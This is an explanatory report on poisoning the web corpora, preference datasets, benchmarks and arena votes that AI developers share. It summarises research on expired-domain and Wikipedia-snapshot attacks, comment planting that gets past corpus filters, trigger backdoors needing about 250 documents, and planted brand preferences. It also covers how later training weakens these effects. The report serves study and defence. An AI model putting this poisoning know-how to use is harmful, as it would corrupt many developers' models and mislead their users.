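# Poisoning the data, votes and benchmarks that many AI developers share

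## The signals AI developers share and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the material an AI system learns from so that the system works worse or does something the attacker wants. In an early demonstration on modern neural networks, in 2017, an attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, and the network learned to misclassify those signs (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*).

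Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone could check. Competing developers often use the same web pages, records of human judgment and tests. A shared signal is any data or score that several developers use to train, select or judge models. Someone who corrupted one might damage many companies' products at once and in the same way. Researchers use the farming term "monoculture" for the underlying condition, in which many decision-makers depend on the same or very similar components.

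### How developers make a language model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to get better at predicting what comes next. Mid-training follows, using selected code, mathematics and scholarly text. In post-training, the model first imitates examples written by experts. It then practises tasks and receives scores for its attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, compares the three stages to reading through humanity's library, studying a textbook and serving an apprenticeship.

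For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and produce the score. For most other requests, developers need preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person or model judged better. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, describe two ways of using these data. A developer can train a reward model to score answers as the judges would, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Or the developer can skip the reward model and train the language model directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair, a method called direct preference optimization.

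Developers also use benchmarks and public rankings to decide which mixture of data to use, which trial version to keep and when to release it. Outsiders who corrupt these signals can therefore influence a model even when they cannot alter its training data. A corrupted benchmark does not change a model's weights by itself, but it can lead a developer to keep the worse of two models.

### Web text

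A web corpus is a large collection of text gathered from websites and filtered for training. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models, and every document in two other prominent corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3, though people tend to think of it as the obvious target for poisoning.

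Corpora built from a common source have a great deal in common, even though each team filters the archive in its own way. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between multilingual corpora and found the largest in Turkish, where FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 share 9.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 13 million documents. In Arabic, FineWeb-2 and CulturaX share 6.11 billion. The fact that two teams kept the same text is limited evidence of its quality, because both chose from the same snapshots of the web, and a planted page that passed one team's filter had a fair chance of passing the other's.

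Developers can choose training data that overlaps little with what others use. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection that reaches beyond web crawls, and reports an overlap of less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names with the 1,000 biggest domains in FineWeb.

All of these corpora are open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable breakdown, and Graf and colleagues warn that the big laboratories' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering. The 97% figure therefore can't be applied to the whole industry. But private crawlers visit the same public web, so two companies with separate crawls may still collect the same planted page.

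### Preference data and the firms that sell it

Djuhera and colleagues studied five open preference datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs), which they call essential building blocks for many open models. Most developers of frontier models, by contrast, do not disclose their preference pairs.

The open datasets are already noisy. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with an independent reward model, it agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of cases for four of the five datasets. Agreement was higher for the fifth, which is devoted to code. Some of the disagreement must come from near-ties and the reward model's own errors. Still, anyone looking for deliberately reversed preferences would have to pick them out from many disagreements that have innocent causes.

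Open datasets are also built from one another. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 influential post-training datasets and trace their sources. They found 430 datasets, connected by 971 links between a dataset and its source. In one collection, open-instruct-v1, more than 46% of the entries were redundant because its makers had included the same material through more than one source. The general reason, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025), is that most new open post-training datasets rework existing ones, and data made from scratch is scarce.

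Mathematical datasets, however, are reused more than general-purpose ones. Li and colleagues found that 19 other datasets build directly on hendrycks_math, a collection of mathematics problems, and that mathematical datasets are on average almost three generations from their sources. General-purpose datasets are on average about one generation from theirs, and the most reused of them, FLAN, has only seven direct descendants. If ancestry indicates how far errors spread, corruption in a mathematical dataset would spread further than corruption in a general-purpose one.

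Closed developers share suppliers, which is a weaker connection than sharing data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all customers of Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to produce training data and judge models, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), presents it as a selling point in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that frontier laboratories and other enterprises use the same expert network, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure. The overlap may also cross borders. EconoTimes, citing Forbes, reports in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

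It is much less clear how much of the product several buyers share. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) cost four to five times as much when the seller promises exclusivity. Buyers evidently pay to have something their rivals lack. The price gap also implies that there is a non-exclusive market, in which several developers can train on the same environment, but there are no public figures on its size.

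A break-in at Mercor, a supplier shared by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, caused problems for all three competitors in the same week or so. Attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library. Meta then suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reported harm was the exposure of personal data and training methods, not the poisoning of training data.

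### Benchmarks, rankings and reputation scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers share benchmarks because two models' scores mean little unless both took the same test, so they all inherit the test's faults. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks examined had substantive problems, which did not take an attacker to create.

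An arena ranking uses votes from the public instead of fixed tasks. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one strength score per model. The best-known arena ranking started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Rival companies quote their places on it, and anyone with a browser can vote.

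Reputation scores such as upvotes, stars, likes and download counts matter at an earlier step, when people decide which data deserve attention. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, in 2019, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. More recently, Li and colleagues picked their 83 datasets partly by downloads and likes on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and datasets. They were choosing datasets to study, not to train on, so this shows only that experts accept such counts as a sign of importance. Of the four kinds of signal, this one has the weakest evidence of current use.

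The categories overlap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often generate instruction data automatically by putting questions from evaluation benchmarks into templates. A poisoned benchmark could therefore corrupt training data as well as evaluation results.

### What counts as poisoning

Fendley and colleagues count any attack on the training or fine-tuning of a language model as poisoning. They separate data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The concern with shared signals is data poisoning. But votes and test questions matter even if no model trains on them, so this report defines poisoning more broadly, as deliberately altering a signal so that whoever relies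 on it gets a worse result or one the attacker controls.

Poisoning is deliberate, but test questions also often get into training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, points out that a Tamil web crawl contains translated Wikipedia articles and exam papers, so benchmark text can arrive without anyone adding it. The effect in that case was small. Leaving out the overlapping sentences changed the base models' translation scores by at most 1.1 points on chrF, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. Other leaks are much larger. Li and colleagues found that a dataset called Caco-1.3M had inherited almost 38% of the questions in the benchmark Omni-Math from earlier datasets, although its makers had never included the benchmark itself. Contamination usually raises a model's scores. It also shows that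 material can be passed on to later developers without their noticing, which is what a poisoner would need.

Gaming a test is deliberate, but the developer does it to raise its own model's score. Huxiu describes Chinese data firms that sell "sprint packs" built from the same sources as a benchmark, or reword the test questions for customers to train on. The same article says that after a five-million-yuan order passed through layers of subcontractors, only the first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. These trade stories are hard to verify. If the last one is true, the padding was fraud and may have hurt the resulting model as much as an attack would have, but nobody was trying to steer the model's behaviour.

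Planting pages for a chatbot to find by live search differs from poisoning its training data, because the chatbot reads the page while composing an answer and its weights don't change. Removing the page should end the effect, whereas text that a model absorbed in training stays absorbed. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to break its safety rules, because in both cases an attack runs from data to model. For shared signals, whether the attack happens during or after training matters more than this similarity. The same planted page can mislead a search tool today and a training run next year.

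Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attackers' goals into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be as simple as planting a belief, such as that one brand of car is better than another. It can also be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also check performance on ordinary inputs, because a good backdoor doesn't change it. Graf and colleagues draw a similar distinction but count jailbreaking a model through its training data as degrading it, where Banerjee and Aarne would call it subversion.

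Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to catch because a weakened model scores lower on capability benchmarks. That is reasonable if the benchmarks are sound, but if the attacker has also tampered with them, the scores may not reveal the sabotage.

### A chain of four links

The worry about shared signals is really four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. An outsider can alter the signal.
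2. The alteration survives processing, such as the filtering of web text or the removal of suspicious votes.
3. What survives changes a model, either through training or through a developer's choice between versions.
4. It changes several developers' models, and changes them alike.

Written as probabilities, this is a product:

P(common harm) = P(altered) × P(survives, if altered) × P(changes a model, if it survives) × P(changes several alike, if it changes one)

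One weak factor makes the product small, even if the others are strong. Survival needs its own measurement because filters on web text discard most planted comments, and the attack depends on how many remain. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control how the data is filtered or selected, or how it affects the model. With post-training data, the attacker's first difficulty is access. Most of the data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need an insider, although users' thumbs-up ratings may offer a way in from outside.

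The last link, correlated failure, separates a shared problem from an ordinary one. It means that several models or developers fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose five developers each run a 5% risk of releasing a model that repeats some planted falsehood. If the risks are independent, all five release such a model about once in 3.2 million cases. If a single poisoned source determines the outcome for all of them, it happens once in 20. A developer looking only at its own 5% risk couldn't tell the two situations apart.

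Common exposure doesn't show which situation holds. Two companies can start from the same crawl but filter it differently, mix in different private data and post-train with different experts, so the poison may affect one model but not the other. Agreement between finished models doesn't show it either, since models also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as a question being hard. The direct test would be to put the same poison through several developers' separate pipelines and compare the resulting models.

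## How planted text reaches shared web corpora

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into the training data, and examined the damage they would do. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an outsider with little money or skill could get them in. They found two ways, both of which exploited how dataset makers collect and distribute their data.

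### Expired domains and predictable snapshots

Makers of large image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses with captions rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, so an image can change after the maker lists it and before a user fetches it. Carlini and colleagues named attacks that exploit this gap "split-view poisoning". The easiest way to carry one out is to buy a listed site's domain name after its owner stops paying for it, then serve different images from the old addresses.

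Researchers checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that all of them linked to domains that were for sale. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images, would have cost about $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the year its makers spent collecting the images.

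The attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, served error messages in place of the pictures, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures for each image they wanted the model to get wrong. The model gave the chosen image the planned wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter wrongly flagged 90% of the chosen harmless images as explicit. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

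Dataset makers can guard against altered pictures by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A download tool can then discard every picture whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six began to publish hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

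A hash check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably most of them for harmless reasons such as resizing. Requiring a match therefore leaves only a third of the dataset. The check was optional for LAION-400M, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

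Split-view poisoning matters less for text archives such as Common Crawl. They store the pages themselves, so planted text has to be on a page when the crawler copies it. An attacker could work out when Wikipedia's pages would be copied.

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl it and instead publishes complete snapshots, which came out twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied them. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit would seldom end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied, a tactic they called frontrunning. Roughly a third of the reversals in their data took more than an hour. From the accuracy of their predictions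 and the speed of reversals, they estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, depending on the language. They did not test this with real edits, and they expected limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses to keep a real attacker well below those rates.

They suggested two changes to the snapshots. If the software visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to the snapshot. It would then miss about 89.5% of malicious edits, assuming each stood for two and a half hours, the average time to detect vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits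 caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker who chose rarely watched articles or whose false statements looked right to the reviewers.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. It has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, mainly to make it simpler and more reliable. In January 2026 it cut the snapshots to one a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The new exports copy from a table of current page versions that the foundation updates daily, according to Phabricator. The Phabricator ticket *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* schedules the exports for the first of the month and reports that exporting the full history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours.

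Monthly snapshots halve an attacker's opportunities, but the date is still public, and the engineers' plans don't include copying pages in random order or allowing a delay for review. They also had no plan to retire the older system's file of article text. A bad edit that hasn't been reverted when the software copies the page can presumably still get into the snapshot.

### Comments on other people's pages

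Since Wikipedia is such a small part of a modern corpus, Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest of the web. Many sites let visitors leave comments, and a crawler saves the comments along with the article above them. An attacker who used this route wouldn't need to own a site or know which pages a developer will collect. Most of the comments would be lost on the way to the corpus, though, and Graf and colleagues devised a method, HALFLIFE, to estimate how many would arrive. It multiplies three probabilities:

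P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it remains after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts the plain text. It is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's cleaning steps.

To estimate the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in the saved pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's own filters: rules on things like length and repetition, a test for English, and a quality classifier. They also checked for duplicate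 documents, which made no difference.

| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all scanned pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5%, so the whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

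These filters accept or reject whole pages, so a planted comment's survival also depends on the article it appears under. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had GPT-4.1 redraft planted comments over several rounds, using the results of each round as feedback. Survival didn't significantly improve, probably because better wording in a comment can do little for a page that fails on other grounds. A developer could do more by removing comments before extracting the text, or by filtering them separately, as Graf and colleagues recommend. Removing all comments would also discard much genuine discussion.

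In experiments covered in the next section, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get that many poisoned pages into the corpus. That total includes pages with no comment section, where the attacker can't post anything. The attacker would actually post about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)).

In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker who didn't register would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough of these, which is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

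They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages would outnumber all the Wikipedia pages in Dolma 3. The 0.13% is an upper limit, which an attacker could reach only by trying every page in the archive.

### Material that crawling and rewriting remove

Adverts seem to be a poor way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites whose owners never review it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty. Adverts appear only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, the code that fills in parts of a page after it loads, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

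Some crawlers behave like a browser, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that does. Most of the ad slots now filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% contained readable text, which was search topics suggested by Google and stray bits of code, not text from advertisers.

JavaScript has also kept some real propaganda out of Common Crawl. Glassbridge is a network of websites through which Chinese public relations firms spread state media stories. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found many of its pages in the archive, but the ones the auditors opened were missing their article text, which was meant to load through JavaScript. Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites did not depend on JavaScript, and the archive captured those in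 full. A propagandist who learned of the problem could easily fix it, but advertisers can't, because ad networks control how adverts load.

Planted text that reaches the corpus may still be lost in rewriting, because some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter, planted four kinds of poison in them and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 pages.

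| Planted material | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to an answer that breaks safety rules | 6.7% (the unsafe answer itself: 70.0%) |
| Claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

A model asked to tidy a paragraph removes gibberish and odd strings of letters, but it is much less likely to remove a fluent opinion. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors but poorly against propaganda. In the arithmetic above, it would raise the number of attempts needed from 190,000 to about 285,000 for a planted opinion, and to more than 15 million for a backdoor that produces gibberish. However, the target of 250 documents comes from work on backdoors, and planting an opinion may take a different number.

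### Moderation and other developers' filters

To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues edited saved copies of pages instead of posting comments. They also checked on a private WordPress site with default settings that a posted comment appears in the extracted text. This is a fair test of extraction and filtering, but it leaves out spam blockers and moderators. The 3.4% is the share of pages that display comments, and the share that would publish an attacker's comment must be lower. If sites stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts and 63,000 comments. A comment also has to stay up until a crawler next visits, and the attacker doesn't know when that will be.

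The 5.5% comes from a single set of filters, and other sets give very different results. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected text from a service that activists run to feed AI crawlers fluent but false material, and ran it through reconstructions of three open pipelines. DCLM's kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. Most of the removals came from one rule about the form of words, which removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the low figures don't mean that DCLM or FineWeb recognised the errors. Superficial formatting can also have a large effect. Changing one feature of a page of computer-generated nonsense raised its survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

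Ordinary pages are a closer comparison for comments, since whether a comment is kept depends on the page around it. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through the same three pipelines. DCLM kept 0.2% of them, FineWeb 8.7% and C4 15.3%. With those rates in place of the 5.5%, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 5 million attempts for DCLM, 120,000 for FineWeb and 67,000 for C4. These figures are rough because the new rates already include some loss in text extraction, but they suggest that one campaign of planted comments could put hundreds of documents into one developer's corpus and hardly any into another's, even if both started from the same crawl.

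Filters for program code seem to offer much less protection. The same activist service produces code, and Zhang and colleagues found errors such as broken logic in 66.5% of the samples they inspected by hand. The filters of StarCoder2, an open programming model, kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of real GitHub code. StarCoder2's developers collect from code repositories rather than web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the bad code to a repository.

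Zhang and colleagues made the one small check of such simulations against a finished corpus. They knew of 36 pages in two 2025 crawls that came from a crawler trap, a site that serves endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time. They searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls and found one of the 36. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of such pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would remain. Nobody has made the same check for planted comments.

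When a developer keeps its training corpus private, outsiders can only test the finished model. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a Russian propaganda site in Common Crawl's 2023 releases, then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of the site's articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. It never did, although it completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Meta's filters may have removed the propaganda site's pages, or Llama may have trained on them without memorising them. The RT article may have been easier to memorise because Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

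## Training experiments with poisoned web text and preference data

Planted text does harm only if a model learns from it. Researchers test how much planted text this takes by adding it to training data and comparing the resulting models with models trained on clean data.

### Backdoors and the number of documents

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs that many.

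The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and in separate runs trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

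Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size when they used 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

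The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in each run, after the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The researchers repeated the test with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its makers publish copies saved throughout training, so anyone can resume training partway. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had read. Each sample was less effective when many were packed into the same training step, possibly because a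 model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour. A poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues then moved to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. In a German-switching version on GPT-3.5, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. They fitted this curve to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number poisoned:

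success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

The success rate stays constant as n grows only if 0.9^β × ln(n/2) stays the same. Raising n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 therefore raises β by only about five. For Llama, the corresponding curve gives an increase of three or four. Other formulas might fit the same data, so these numbers are only a guide to how little the clean examples matter.

Other training settings matter more. Lowering GPT-3.5's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every developer. It may also change at larger scales, because these experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens and commercial developers train on trillions.

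If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant, a shared corpus is more dangerous. A developer who combines a public corpus with an equal amount of clean private text halves the share of poisoned documents but not their number. The number falls only if the developer discards documents. Training on a random tenth of the corpus, for example, would include about 25 of 250 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments.

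Filtering also discards documents. If an attacker planted text on 5,000 pages of a crawl, and those pages survived at the rates given above for ordinary web pages, about 10 would remain after DCLM's filters, 435 after FineWeb's and 765 after C4's. If 250 were enough to backdoor a model in every case, the attack could backdoor models trained on FineWeb and C4 but leave those trained on DCLM unaffected.

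### Poison that lowers general quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matched clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. They corrupted the data at random, at higher rates than backdoor researchers use, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

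perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. C and a are fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and length of training. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, tenfold if a is 1, and about threefold if a is 0.5.

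The researchers first proved that the exponent a should normally be 2 if a model has settled at its best possible weights and the poison changes its training objective smoothly. A small amount of poison then shifts the weights a small distance from the optimum, and because the loss is flat there, the damage grows with the square of that distance. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so at least one condition must fail in practice.

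Their explanation is that much useful information comes from rare, extreme examples. They built a simplified model, a form of linear regression, in which the learner caps the influence of any one example. A low cap throws away valuable rare examples, while a high cap gives poison more influence. With the best compromise between the two, the exponent depends on q, which measures how quickly extreme values become rarer:

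- If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, a = q/(q + 2).
- If every feature has plenty of examples, a = 2 − 2/q.

With q = 2, these formulas give exponents of 0.5 and 1. The lower exponent arises because each feature has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can outweigh them, whereas many clean examples would reduce its effect.

This may help explain why extra clean text did not weaken the backdoors. A trigger is an extremely rare feature that ordinary text almost never contains, so adding more of that text adds almost nothing to outweigh the poison. However, Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and their theory doesn't predict a threshold of 250 documents. Applying their regression results to real language models also requires assumptions, and they warn that the power law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares of poison.

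The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. General damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned, so an attacker trying to sabotage everyone who uses it would need more poisoned documents as the corpus grew. A backdoor depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents, so a larger corpus offers little protection and may even make the attack easier, because there are more places to plant them.

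### Planted opinions

Poisoning a model with propaganda doesn't require a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one competitor over the other in three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with favourable answers, planted 40 in the training text and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, mostly ordinary web text from Dolma 3.

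For each test question, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% meant no preference. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the score rose by about 19 to 21 points at every model size.

Graf and colleagues varied the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned documents, but their results allow a rough check of which matters more. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 2.6 billion tokens and the 709-million-parameter model on about 28 billion, so a poisoned share of 0.01% for the smaller model and 0.001% for the larger one gives similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. The scores rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. With ten times as much poison,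 they rose by 18.6 and 17.6. The match is less close for other sizes. With between 520,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, the score rose by 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model and 11.2 in the largest model. Still, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share does, which agrees with Souly and colleagues.

Planted text that did not look like a chatbot transcript, either marked only as question and answer or left unlabeled, still moved the scores by about 17 to 20 points before any later training. This matters for comments on web pages, where a formal transcript would be easy to filter out.

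### What later training removes

No commercial developer releases a model straight after pretraining, so Graf and colleagues put their models through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers to requests. The examples covered conversation and safe behaviour and contained none of the poison. Much of the planted preference disappeared, especially in the larger models. The table gives the results for the highest poison rate, 0.1%.

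| Parameters | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The decline is not perfectly steady, since the largest model kept more of the effect than the next largest. The effects remaining in these two models are small enough that their order may mean little. At 1.3 billion parameters, the medium dose left a slightly larger shift after tuning than the highest dose did. Unlabelled text left almost no effect in the two largest models, while text in question-and-answer form still moved their scores by two or three points. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

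Souly and colleagues also found that later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German-switching backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training, in a way they couldn't explain. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on enough clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

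Souly and colleagues then tried a rough imitation of safety training. Switching to German stood in for misbehaviour, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. In Pythia, a similar procedure with 2,000 examples cut the rate nearly to zero. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against, whereas a developer facing a real backdoor might not. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

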